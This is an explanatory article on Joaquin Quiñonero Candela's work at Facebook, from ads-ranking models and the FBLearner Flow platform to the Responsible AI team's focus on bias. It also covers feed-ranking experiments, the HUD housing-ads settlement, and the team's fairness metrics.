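# Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's leadership of Facebook's Responsible AI work

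## What did Quiñonero Candela build at Facebook before working on responsible AI?

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela is a machine-learning engineer who worked at Facebook, now called Meta, from 2012 to 2021. Machine learning is software that works out rules from examples. For his first six years at Facebook, he ran teams that used it to choose which ads and posts people saw. In April 2018 he turned to the social effects of those systems, first with a small team called the Society and AI Lab (SAIL) and later as technical lead for Responsible AI (RAI), the larger team that grew out of it.

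He trained as a telecommunications engineer in Spain. A signal-processing professor there, one of the country's neural-network pioneers, got him hooked on systems that learn from data, he recalled in OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025). Most of the dates below come from Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, a third-party copy of his LinkedIn profile from May 2026. That is a weak source, but MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Perspectives* (2021) gives the same sequence of posts until he left Facebook, and the same month for his departure.

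| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | Doctorate in machine learning, Technical University of Denmark |
| 2004–2006 | Postdoctoral research in Germany, mainly at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen |
| 2007–May 2012 | Microsoft, in Cambridge, England |
| May 2012–early 2014 | Facebook: engineering manager in ads |
| 2014–April 2018 | Facebook: head of Applied Machine Learning |
| April 2018–November 2019 | Facebook: director of SAIL |
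| November 2019–September 2021 | Facebook: technical lead for responsible AI |
| February 2022–March 2024 | LinkedIn |
| From March 2024 | OpenAI, since February 2026 in a hands-on technical post |

At Microsoft he worked on ads for the search engine Bing and came to lead the team that predicted which ads people would click. The ads such a system shows determine the clicks it later learns from, so engineers cannot tell directly from old logs what a changed system would have done. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2013), a paper from this work that he wrote with Léon Bottou and others, proposes adding small random variations to the live system and then reweighting the logged results to estimate those of the changed system.

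Karen Hao's *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, reports that Quiñonero Candela visited a friend at Facebook's headquarters in March 2012 and signed an offer within a week. Hao interviewed him repeatedly and also spoke with current and former staff. Facebook was about to go public and wanted more money from ads.

### From predictions to a ranking

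Few people at Facebook knew machine learning in 2012. By Quiñonero Candela's account on Gradient Dissent's *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*, a podcast interview he gave while still at the company, the two big uses were News Feed, the stream of posts on each user's home screen, and ads. Both were ranking problems, and both rested on binary classifiers. A binary classifier is a model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability, for example how likely this person is to click on this post. Facebook had separate classifiers for clicks, comments, shares and so on. People then gave each reaction a weight, and the score of a post was the weighted sum of its probabilities:

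$$\text{score} = w_{\text{click}}\,p_{\text{click}} + w_{\text{comment}}\,p_{\text{comment}} + w_{\text{share}}\,p_{\text{share}}$$

Content ranking means computing such a score for every post a user might see and putting the highest first. As an illustration, with invented numbers, let a click count 1, a comment 5 and a share 10:

| Post | Click | Comment | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
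| A quarrel about local parking | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

The quarrel ranks first, although the user is three times as likely to click on the photo. If the weights for comments and shares drop to 1 and 2, the photo ranks first, with a score of 0.33 to the quarrel's 0.22, even though the predictions are the same. Whoever sets the weights decides what belongs at the top of a feed, however accurate the classifiers become.

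All the reactions in the sum are forms of engagement, Facebook's term for measured use of the platform. Engagement also includes return visits. Hao describes one metric for these, L6/7, the fraction of people who logged in on six of the previous seven days. Ads worked in much the same way, with models predicting clicks and conversions, such as a purchase after seeing the ad. These responses were closely tied to revenue because advertisers bid and paid for them.

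### The ads model of 2012

The model that Quiñonero Candela found in the ads team had two stages. The first was a large set of boosted decision trees. A decision tree routes its input through a series of questions (is the user on a phone? has the user clicked on this advertiser before?) to one of several leaves. Boosting means building trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Facebook trained the trees to predict an event, such as a click, but then used each tree to sort every pairing of a user and an ad into one of about a dozen categories, which were the tree's leaves.

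The second stage was a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is. It learned a fresh weight for every leaf of every tree, added up the weights of the leaves where a given case had landed, and turned the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{click}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{t} w_{t,\,\ell_t(x)} + \sum_j v_j x_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\ell_t(x)$ is the leaf of tree $t$ that case $x$ falls into, the $x_j$ are other numerical inputs that bypass the trees, and $b$ is a constant. There were hundreds of trees, perhaps a couple of thousand. With a thousand trees of twelve leaves each, the regression would hold 12,000 leaf weights and use a thousand of them for any one prediction. Engineers rebuilt the trees only every few weeks, but the regression took little compute and kept learning from live data, so it could adjust to changes in behaviour between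 rebuilds. The trees also spared engineers much of the work of rescaling raw inputs.

He called the arrangement "a hack", but *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), which Xinran He wrote with Quiñonero Candela and other colleagues, reports that the combination beat either method alone by over 3%. Facebook had more than 750 million daily users and a million active advertisers at the time. The improvement was large for the field. On the podcast, he remembered ads engineers being happy with a new model that gained a tenth or two of a percentage point.

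Credit for this model is less clear than Hao's article suggests. Hao writes that Quiñonero Candela created some of the first algorithms for targeting Facebook's users with content fitted to their interests, but he said of the two-stage design, "That's what I found when I got there." His more modest account of the design is probably right, and Facebook's personalised ranking is older still. Mike Schroepfer, then the chief technology officer, told Higginbotham (2016), in *Inside Facebook’s Biggest Artificial Intelligence Project Ever*, that the company first tried machine learning on News Feed in 2006, in a "rudimentary" way. From 2012, Quiñonero Candela's team added a stream of better models and, most importantly, a faster way of making them.

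### Weekly releases before better models

Quiñonero Candela thought the problem was "begging for" a neural network, which would replace the two-stage model and train all its layers together. This was still a minority view in 2012, when neural networks had only just had their first famous success, in image recognition. But he decided to leave the model alone. It bothered him more that a new idea took six weeks, sometimes two months, to get from a first experiment to live use, so he set the team a goal of shipping new models every week.

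The delay had mundane causes. Engineers ran experiments on their own development servers, with settings that colleagues could not easily copy. As Facebook added places to show ads, it added teams, which unknowingly solved the same problems several times. Data pipelines for training differed from those for live predictions. Quiñonero Candela responded by automating every step he could and making every experiment visible to everyone, with the name of the person who had run it.

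This work did not produce better ads in the first months. Quiñonero Candela recalled that at the end of 2012, with revenue still flat, his manager met him in a coffee shop and asked why he had not been shipping many models. He answered that the team was about to slow down even more. A couple of dozen people took this gamble with management's consent, and it succeeded. Hao reports that within a year, the time to build, train and test a model had fallen to one week, from six to eight. This meant a team could try about fifty successive models a year, up from between six and nine.

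Facebook's May 2016 engineering post *Introducing FBLearner Flow* gives the general reasoning: in the company's early work, the largest gains in accuracy came more often from quick experiments, better inputs and tuning than from fundamentally different algorithms. Facebook was judging its own approach, so the claim deserves some skepticism. But it fits the rule of thumb Quiñonero Candela gave on the podcast, that between 20% and 50% of the time an older, simpler method matches a fashionable one at far lower cost.

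In the summer of 2013, the News Feed ranking team began working with his team. Their work was similar, since a model that predicts who will click on an ad has much the same form as one that predicts who will like or share a post.

### Applied Machine Learning and FBLearner Flow

Hao writes that the success in News Feed caught the attention of Schroepfer and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. They decided to invest heavily in AI and set up two groups. Facebook AI Research (FAIR), led by the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, did basic research, while Applied Machine Learning (AML), led by Quiñonero Candela, put machine learning into products. Both groups sat beside Zuckerberg's desk, and Quiñonero Candela told Hao that for a couple of years he was always a few steps away from it.

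The sources give different dates for the start of AML. Hao's chronology puts Quiñonero Candela's promotion at about March 2014, and his profile gives February. Yet Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Examples of Machine Learning and Data Science at Facebook* (2014), the notice for a talk he gave that August, still describes him as managing the Advertising Optimization organization, and Higginbotham writes that Facebook formed AML in September 2015. Perhaps he took on the wider job in 2014 and Facebook formalized the group only later, but the sources leave this unclear. By April 2016, AML employed about 100 people, twice as many as FAIR, and Facebook was using its own translation models instead of Microsoft's on two billion News Feed items a day.

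The group's most consequential product was FBLearner Flow, an internal platform for training, sharing and deploying models. Work on it began in late 2014, and it built the ads team's practices into software for the whole company. An expert wrote a workflow, a complete recipe for training and evaluating a type of model, out of small reusable steps. Flow identified which steps depended on others and ran the independent ones in parallel across many machines. It also generated a form from the workflow's list of required inputs, so an engineer who knew little about machine learning could fill it in and launch a run. Flow saved every run in a searchable archive. Anyone could look up a colleague's experiment, compare its results with their own, start a variant and deploy the best model, all from the same screen.

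Hao reports that by mid-2016 more than a quarter of Facebook's engineering team had used it and that it had trained over a million models. Both figures match the May 2016 post, which Hao's article links to, so the company is the only source for them. Higginbotham's figures of about 750 engineers and 40 product teams in March 2016, also from Facebook, are compatible with Hao's. According to the post, fewer than 150 people had written the workflows that everyone else was using. Most of the million models were probably discarded attempts, because the figure counts models trained and, according to the post, an engineer may need hundreds of experiments to find one useful new input.

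Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told Higginbotham that large companies regularly make the mistake of building a common platform, only to discover that each application needs something different. Facebook's best counterexample was Instagram, which in early 2016 wanted to replace its chronological feed with a ranked one. According to Mims (2017), in *How Facebook’s Master Algorithm Powers the Social Network*, three or four engineers built the ranked feed in less than five weeks by cloning the News Feed algorithm and adjusting it. The figure came from Quiñonero Candela himself. Instagram was an easy case because its feed of friends' posts was much like Facebook's, but it shows how little work it could now take to adapt a ranking method from one product to another.

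It is safer to credit Quiñonero Candela's group with building the platform, although Hao writes that he "built" it. Jeffrey Dunn, an engineer whom The Next Platform describes as another veteran of click prediction at Microsoft, presented it to the public. Quiñonero Candela supplied the aim, which came from his time at Microsoft, where he thought each new algorithm stayed within the team that invented it.

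### The test for going live

Hundreds of engineers can train models on FBLearner Flow, and Hao reports that a new model's effect on engagement determines whether it reaches the public. A team tests the model on a small subset of users and measures the change in likes, comments, shares and other engagement metrics. If the model reduces engagement too much, the team discards it. Otherwise the model goes live, and monitoring continues. Krishna Gade, the engineering manager for News Feed from 2016 to 2018, said that his engineers got a notification every few days when likes or comments were down, and then looked for the cause and for models that needed retraining.

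The account of the testing comes from Gade, who was in a position to know. Facebook's engineering post covers training, comparing and deploying models but does not mention an engagement threshold. The company did use engagement as a measure of success, and Higginbotham's article reports that machine-made video captions had raised it by 15%. Schroepfer said in the same article that Facebook also reviewed new products with focus groups and direct feedback from users.

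Quiñonero Candela's group built tools that made it quick and easy to produce models that predicted reactions. Hao credits the engagement test to "the company" and names no designer, and the person who described its daily operation ran News Feed, not AML. Product teams also had plenty of their own expertise. Jerome Pesenti, who later headed AI at Facebook, told Turck in *Facebook as an AI company* that more machine-learning engineers worked outside the central AI organisation than in it. Most likely, then, AML supplied the tools and many of the models, while product teams and the executives above them chose what to optimise and what to release.

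According to Hao, Facebook applied the same test to models that reordered posts and models that caught content that broke its rules. A better hate speech detector could therefore fail if it reduced comments and shares too much, though Hao doesn't give the threshold.

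## What was the Responsible AI team asked to do, and why did it concentrate on bias?

In March 2018 news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had secretly taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. Quiñonero Candela was due to speak about AI, ethics and privacy at a conference on 23 March. He considered cancelling but went, and told the audience that the past five days had been his hardest at the company. This account comes from Hao, whose investigation is also the main source for the events that followed.

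Schroepfer asked him to start a team to examine how Facebook's algorithms affected society, a brief that Hao calls "a little vague." Quiñonero Candela accepted because he thought he could do more good by helping to turn the company around than by leaving. SAIL began in April with five people from different parts of Facebook. One of them, the research scientist Isabel Kloumann, brought an early version of a tool for measuring bias in AI models. Bias here means discrimination against a group of users, as when an ad system shows job openings to white people but not to minorities. Quiñonero Candela was also reading the research on algorithmic fairness and talking to civil rights experts and moral philosophers, so bias was one of the team's subjects from the start.

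Another proposal was meant to reduce polarisation, according to a former leader in Facebook's AI organisation who attended some of the early meetings and spoke to Hao anonymously. Software that detects opinions in text would identify comments expressing extreme views, and Facebook would hide them by default, with an option to reveal them. The team also discussed what powers it should have. It would begin by writing guidelines for product teams, and it hoped eventually to evaluate AI projects for the whole company and stop those that broke the guidelines. But former employees said that it was hard to get money or support for work that did not help Facebook grow. SAIL received few resources, and many of its ideas were never carried out.

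### The meeting of 20 September 2018

On 29 August 2018, before the US midterm elections, Trump spread the hashtag #StopTheBias on Twitter. He and other Republican leaders were accusing Facebook, Twitter and Google of suppressing conservatives, a charge that Hao says has since been debunked. On 20 September, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since SAIL's creation. According to Hao, Zuckerberg wanted to know everything Quiñonero Candela had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from content-moderation models. By the end of the meeting, bias was Quiñonero Candela's top priority, and he had more money and a bigger team.

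Hao's explanation of the team's focus depends heavily on this meeting, but Hao does not identify who described it. The one quotation attached to it, that the leadership had been "very, very pushy about making sure we scale this aggressively", comes from Rachad Alao, who joined Facebook in April 2019, seven months later. Alao could confirm that executives wanted the bias work to expand, but not what Zuckerberg had said at the meeting. Quiñonero Candela was in the room and spent many hours talking to Hao, so the account may well come from him. The link to Trump's tweet is a plausible inference from the dates and from earlier reporting on how Zuckerberg dealt with Republicans, but no document or named witness confirms it.

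### Responsible AI and its two leaders

SAIL merged with a data privacy team in 2020 to form RAI. Hao calls Quiñonero Candela the leader of RAI, whereas Facebook's chief technology officer wrote in March 2021 that Alao "leads Facebook's Responsible AI efforts". Their titles explain most of the discrepancy, since Alao was the engineering director and Quiñonero Candela the technical lead. Normally an engineering director runs the staff and the budget while a technical lead sets the technical direction, though neither Hao nor the chief technology officer says how the two divided the work. It is therefore safer to describe Quiñonero Candela's role by 2021 as founder and technical head of the effort than as manager of everything the team did.

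The fullest statement of RAI's remit came out in June 2021, three years after SAIL began. Facebook (2021) organised the work under five pillars:

- privacy and security
- fairness and inclusion
- robustness and safety
- transparency and control
- accountability and governance

Principles from the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had heavily influenced the list. The team was measuring bias in models, creating a scale to rate each product's progress on fairness, and developing standard documentation for models. It had also "begun developing" an impact assessment for AI, which Facebook hoped would complement its existing reviews of new products. SAIL's members had once hoped for the power to stop projects, and the assessment was the closest RAI had come to having it.

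Facebook distinguished RAI from its Integrity teams, which enforced the rules on content. The company used "Integrity" as a broad term for problems such as misinformation, hate speech and polarisation. The 2021 post treats ranking mostly as something to explain to users and let them adjust. None of RAI's pillars included deciding what the ranking should reward.

### Hao's explanation, step by step

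Hao argues that Facebook's choices all followed from Zuckerberg's desire for growth, and that RAI "got pigeonholed" into bias as a result. The argument starts from the claim that ranking for engagement favours inflammatory content, which several documents support. In a public note of November 2018, Zuckerberg included a chart showing that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules. In an internal presentation from 2016, Monica Lee, a Facebook researcher, attributed 64% of all joins to extremist groups to the company's recommendation tools. In 2017 the chief product officer, Chris Cox, set up a task force that found a correlation between maximising engagement and polarisation. Hao takes the last two from the Wall Street Journal, which had seen internal documents. An anonymous former AI researcher, who joined in 2018, also said that "study after study" had shown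 users becoming more polarised over time.

These are different claims. The chart shows what people react to, the 64% refers to suggested groups rather than the feed, and a correlation does not establish the direction of cause. Only the anonymous researcher says ranking changed people's views, and Hao gives no figures from those studies.

The next step in the argument is that reducing such content would slow growth. The task force acknowledged in a mid-2018 document that some of its proposed fixes were "antigrowth". Most of them were not adopted, and the task force disbanded. Facebook disputed the Journal's reporting in a blog post. The engagement test described by Gade, a named source, also supports this step, since Facebook could discard any model that reduced engagement too much. The anonymous researcher also recalled a proposal to stop maximising engagement alone for users who seemed depressed,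 because they could spiral into ever more negative material. He said leaders hesitated. A Facebook spokesperson said she could find no documentation of the proposal, which is weaker than a denial.

The researcher contrasted this with a project that leaders pushed hard, a model to detect people about to livestream their suicide. It required no change to ranking and hardly affected engagement. He called the project "more of a PR stunt". Facebook replied that the team had since identified users at risk and increased the number of wellness checks, but the company publishes no figures on accuracy.

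Hao then argues that work on bias relieved political and regulatory pressure without hurting growth. This is the least documented part of the argument. It relies on the timing of the September meeting and on Schroepfer's prediction, which Hao paraphrases, that Congress would soon regulate algorithmic discrimination. Facebook disputed both motives. A spokesperson said the company had set up the team because this "was the right thing to do", which doesn't answer Hao's question of why the team put bias first.

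Hao's reporting supports a more ordinary explanation for the focus on bias. By 2018, prominent studies had made biased algorithms a growing concern among AI researchers, and SAIL already had a tool for measuring bias and a director who was reading the literature. The team would probably have done a good deal of work on bias without Zuckerberg's intervention. His intervention better explains why bias got funding and the other ideas did not.

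The conclusion that RAI never had responsibility for ranking and misinformation is the best supported part. Hao asked Facebook for a list of all its integrity projects and found no team with a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation. A spokesperson said that Facebook did not give such work to a single team, and that teams with the relevant expertise each dealt with ranking and misinformation in their own part of the platform. Yet Schroepfer had earlier told Hao that the company created a dedicated team when an area was important, urgent and poorly defined. He added that product teams take on more as an area matures, so the two statements conflict less than Hao suggests. Still, the effect of ranking on misinformation was surely important and poorly defined in 2018, so by Schroepfer's rule it should have had a team.

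In his November 2018 note, Zuckerberg proposed training models to detect "borderline" posts and rank them lower in the feed. Hao objects that the detectors need thousands or even millions of examples of each new kind of falsehood, and that the ranking system keeps promoting whatever they miss. That is a fair criticism of the method, but the plan shows that other people at Facebook were working on how ranking affected harmful content.

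### Replies after publication

Facebook seems to have expected a different article. Hao said that the company had supplied a draft of a research paper on fairness and timed the paper's release to coincide with the story. On 12 March 2021, the day after publication, LeCun wrote on Twitter that the piece was "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent". He did not identify the errors in the posts collected in The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021). He argued that rising polarisation was unique to America and older than Facebook, that polarisation had fallen in many countries where people used Facebook just as much, and that cable news and talk radio were to blame. Facebook had admitted failing to prevent the incitement of violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. LeCun wrote that the company had hired Burmese-speaking moderators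 and built translation and detection systems to address hate speech there, though "certainly not quickly enough to prevent some bad things from happening".

All this concerns whether Facebook causes polarisation and how hard it tried to stop abuse, not Hao's account of why RAI worked on bias. MIT Technology Review did make two corrections, one to the date Alao joined and one to make clear that Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of global policy, had not himself used Fairness Flow, the tool that grew out of Kloumann's prototype.

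Facebook responded later that month with *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone*, a post by Kloumann and Tannen. They described RAI's purpose as advancing the field of responsible AI and spreading its results through Facebook, and they acknowledged that AI systems could affect "the spread of misinformation". Most of the post is about Fairness Flow, and it does not mention Hao's article or feed ranking. VentureBeat read the post as pushback against the charge that RAI was "essentially irrelevant" to Facebook's bigger problems. Os Keyes, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told the site that, as a response to the criticism, the post read as "more of an effort to pretend it never happened".

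In their last interview, a month after rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Hao asked Quiñonero Candela what part Facebook had played. He first talked about diversity in the AI teams. When asked again, he said he did not know that he had an easy answer. He said that changing ranking to curb misinformation and extremism was the job of other teams and that it was "not feasible" for RAI to study everything, though he vaguely allowed that this might change. He also thought AI was unfairly blamed, since people would spread lies and hate speech without it. When Hao asked whether algorithms had really done nothing to change the problem, he said he honestly did not know.

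### Experiments on the feed

Researchers have since tested part of what he said he didn't know. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several experiments on consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the best known, which replaced some users' ranked feeds for three months with feeds that showed the newest posts first. The samples were 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to the lead author's school (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

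Engagement fell a great deal with the chronological feed. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, compared with 37% more for those with the chronological feed. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 43% less uncivil content, as one would expect from Hao's argument. But it also contained 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, when one would expect less if ranking were the main reason people saw misinformation. It made no significant difference to polarisation or political knowledge.

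Other experiments in the project also did not change attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that cutting what 23,377 people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. Removing reshared posts from feeds reduced untrustworthy content by 30.6%, but also had no significant effect on polarisation. The academics had the final say over what they published. However, the project's appointed observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers" (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

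The comparison was also flawed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed during the experiment to reduce the spread of lies about voter fraud. Using other data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% in that period. They conclude that the changes may explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage.

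The emergency changes may not account for the whole gap. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to 68.8% more in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed would have had 0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78 times as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed, or about 22% less. This is a rough check, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. The emergency changes also show that Facebook could reduce misinformation through ranking when it wanted to. Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who claimed that the company later dropped the measures in the interest of growth.

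Switching one person's feed to chronological order also doesn't change what everyone else posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, which compares ranked and chronological timelines on Twitter, describes how an algorithm changes what people write by rewarding certain posts, which then fill chronological feeds too. An experiment on individual users can't detect that effect.

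*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in Science in 2025, describes a later experiment that targeted the inflammatory content itself. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' for a week, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

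People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The effects are small, and the margins of error only just exclude zero, but the paper compares each to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Ranking can therefore affect hostility, at least for a week and among people who see a fair amount of politics on X. This supports the first step of Hao's argument better than anything in the article.

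The results give less support to the claim that a calmer feed must reduce growth. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. Where they pushed hostile posts down, the repost rate was 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and the like rate was 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. That part of the study had 727 participants, so these differences could be due to chance. But if they were real, a company that discards models for losing engagement would notice them.

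### The housing ads case

Facebook's most expensive kind of bias to fix was probably in ads, where Quiñonero Candela had started, although Hao treats bias as the safe subject for the company. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with discrimination in housing ads. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook settles lawsuit stemming from HUD discrimination complaint* recounts that part of the complaint was about advertisers' ability to exclude groups such as "moms of grade school kids" or people interested in "Hijab Fashion".

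The other part was about how ads were delivered. Facebook's models steer ads toward the people most likely to respond, so an ad aimed at a whole city can still reach mostly one sex or race. HUD alleged that the models inferred protected attributes such as race and used them to choose who saw housing ads. According to Hao, Facebook was running thousands of models at the time and had measured almost none of them for bias.

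The case settled in June 2022, nine months after Quiñonero Candela had left. The lawsuit was the Justice Department's first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied any wrongdoing. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists the penalty as $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for Meta. More importantly, Meta had to stop using a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing audience, and had to build a Variance Reduction System for housing ads.

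This system compares the people eligible to see an ad with the people who see it. If women make up 50% of the first group and 65% of the second, the variance is 15%, and the system has to shift later showings towards men. The Justice Department set a target for the end of 2023 that covered the great majority of housing ads. Variance was to be no more than 10% for sex on 91.7% of those ads, and no more than 10% for estimated race or ethnicity on 81.0% of them.

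*External evaluation of discrimination mitigation efforts* (2025) found that the system reduces variance but raises what advertisers pay for each person reached. The settlement's targets are also based on showings rather than people, so Meta could in principle meet one by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few members of a group. It could also equalise access by reducing it for everyone. Hao's contrast between work on bias, which cost little, and work on ranking, which cost a lot, therefore holds for measuring bias but not for removing it from ad delivery, where the correction raised costs and Meta built it under a court settlement. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that it was "a question of will" and that feasibility had never been the obstacle.

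Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend the system to US job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. Guidehouse, the independent reviewer, verified that Meta had met its targets for housing ads from May to August 2024. The settlement was to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department's letter to the court. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs the system without court oversight.

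## How did Quiñonero Candela and the team define and measure fairness?

To remove bias from a model, a team first has to decide what an unbiased model would do. Quiñonero Candela gave his fullest public answer in his 2020 interview with Gradient Dissent. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists all have several definitions of fairness, he said, and many of them are incompatible, so anyone building a system has to pick. He described three:

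- minimum quality of service: the system works well enough for every group, even if it works better for some
- equality: the system treats every group alike
- equity: the system gives extra help to groups with a history of disadvantage

A product can meet the minimum and still fail on equality. Facebook's Portal was a video-calling device with a camera that followed the speaker. Simonite (2019) reports that a prototype focused on a white man instead of the Black programme manager who was speaking. The manager found that the training data contained too few women and people with darker skin. The revised camera met Facebook's goal of recognising men and women of three skin tones more than 90% of the time, but it still did worse for women and for people with the darkest skin.

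Equity is the hardest of the three to put into code, because someone has to decide how much extra help a group should get. Quiñonero Candela knew of no exact science for this and thought the head of a product should decide. He called such choices "questions that an AI engineer like me should be asking, but not answering." Each definition leads to a different formula, so an engineer who picks one because it looks mathematically reasonable has made a political choice, perhaps without noticing. He wanted engineers to consult local staff, policy experts and outsiders, and his team was building a framework of questions for the engineers to ask. He also advised engineers to break results down by age, gender and location instead of relying on averages, and to ask whether they would still launch if a sizeable group got the worst results.

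### The Indian election of 2019

His main example was India's general election, with almost a billion eligible voters. Facebook could not hire enough people to review more than a fraction of the posts, so it used a "civic classifier" to predict which ones discussed social or political issues and sent those to reviewers first. The reviewers looked for material such as lies about the date of the vote.

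The team chose equality as its definition of fairness, so that everyone in India would get comparable protection. If the classifier worked only in Hindi, speakers of other languages would get less. Caste and religion were the most important local divisions, but Facebook had no data on either, and Quiñonero Candela thought it dangerous for a company to hold such records. The team instead used language and region as stand-ins, covering roughly fifteen languages, as he remembered it.

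The team first checked that it had enough training examples for each combination of language and region. It then compared the ordinary labels with a set of expensive, high-quality ones to see whether labelers made more mistakes for some groups. Finally, it checked the model's calibration. If a classifier is calibrated, about 60% of the posts it scores at 0.6 are what it predicts, and the team wanted this to hold in every language.

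Suppose reviewers read every post that scores 0.6 or more. In a language where scores are too high, perhaps only 40% of the posts at 0.6 are civic, and reviewers waste time on the rest. In a language where scores are too low, a post with a 60% chance of being civic might score 0.4, and nobody reads it. Calibration corrects both errors without requiring Facebook to put the same effort into every language, so a language with more political content would still get more reviewers.

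The method had two weaknesses. First, the classifier Quiñonero Candela described predicted only whether a post was civic, though he sometimes spoke as if the score were the chance that the post broke the rules. A community that discussed little politics but received many lies could therefore get few reviewers, even if the scores were well calibrated. Second, language is a rough substitute for religion. Scores could be right for Hindi speakers as a whole but too low for Muslims who spoke Hindi, and Facebook had no data to check this. Facebook's civil rights audit, an outside review completed in July 2020, describes the project but gives no error rates by language.

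### A formula for equal treatment

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), the paper that Facebook had offered to Hao, sets out the team's method in full. It divides fairness into three levels. At the product level, a company asks whether a product's goals are fair to the people it affects. At the policy level, it asks whether its rules suit different groups, and at the implementation level, whether models and human labelers apply those rules evenly. Quiñonero Candela is one of sixteen authors listed alphabetically, so the paper doesn't show how much of the work was his.

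The mathematics covers only implementation. It starts from the cost ratio, $c$, which is how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive. In content moderation, a false positive means removing an acceptable post and a false negative means missing one that breaks the rules. If a system acts on every case with a score above $t$, the total cost of its errors is:

$$\text{cost}(t) = FP(t) + c \times FN(t)$$

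The paper's example is a doctor deciding who should have chemotherapy. Imagine raising the threshold slightly, so that a few more patients go untreated, and let $p$ be the fraction of them who have cancer. For each patient, the change saves $1-p$ in needless treatment and costs $cp$ in missed cancer. The best threshold is where the two are equal:

$$1-p = cp \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

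Bakalar and colleagues call this probability at the cut-off the implied threshold. If missing a cancer is four times worse than treating a healthy person, it is 1/5, and the doctor should treat everyone whose risk is above 20%. The number of patients at each level of risk does not appear in the formula, so the same threshold is best for women and men:

| Risk of cancer | Women (with cancer) | Men (with cancer) | Treat? |
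|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | No |
| 16% | 6 (1) | 12 (2) | No |
| 25% | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | Yes |
| 50% | 10 (5) | 6 (3) | Yes |

The doctor misses two of the nine cancers among women, a false negative rate of 22%, and three of the seven among men, a rate of 43%. More of the men's cancers happen to fall in the low-risk categories.

The calculation also works in reverse. If a doctor treats women whose risk is at least 25% and men whose risk is at least 16%, those thresholds imply that a missed cancer is 3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment for women and about 5 times as bad for men, whether or not anyone intended the difference.

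In practice, a model's scores may be badly calibrated, and few posts score exactly at the cut-off. The team therefore took posts with scores near the cut-off, fitted a line that gave the most weight to the closest ones, and used the line to estimate what share of posts at the cut-off were violations. If this estimate differed between groups, the system was applying different standards to them.

### Why the team rejected equal error rates

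A popular alternative is to require the same false negative rate for each group. In the cancer example, the doctor could nearly achieve this by no longer treating the eight women at 25% risk. The women's rate would rise to 44%, close to the men's 43%, but two more women would go without treatment they needed and no man would be better off. Treating the twelve men at 16% risk would reach two more men with cancer but give chemotherapy to ten healthy men, which would also do more harm than good by the doctor's own weighting of missed cancers against unnecessary treatment.

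This argument depends on the relative harm of the two kinds of error being the same for both groups. If the cancer were more aggressive in women, the doctor should use a lower threshold for them, even though that would widen the gap in false negative rates. In content moderation, a wrongful removal hurts the author, while a missed violation hurts readers. Bakalar and colleagues leave the weighing of these harms to product and policy staff. If staff decide that filtering out a good post is ten times worse than letting spam through, $c$ is 0.1 and the implied threshold rises to 0.91.

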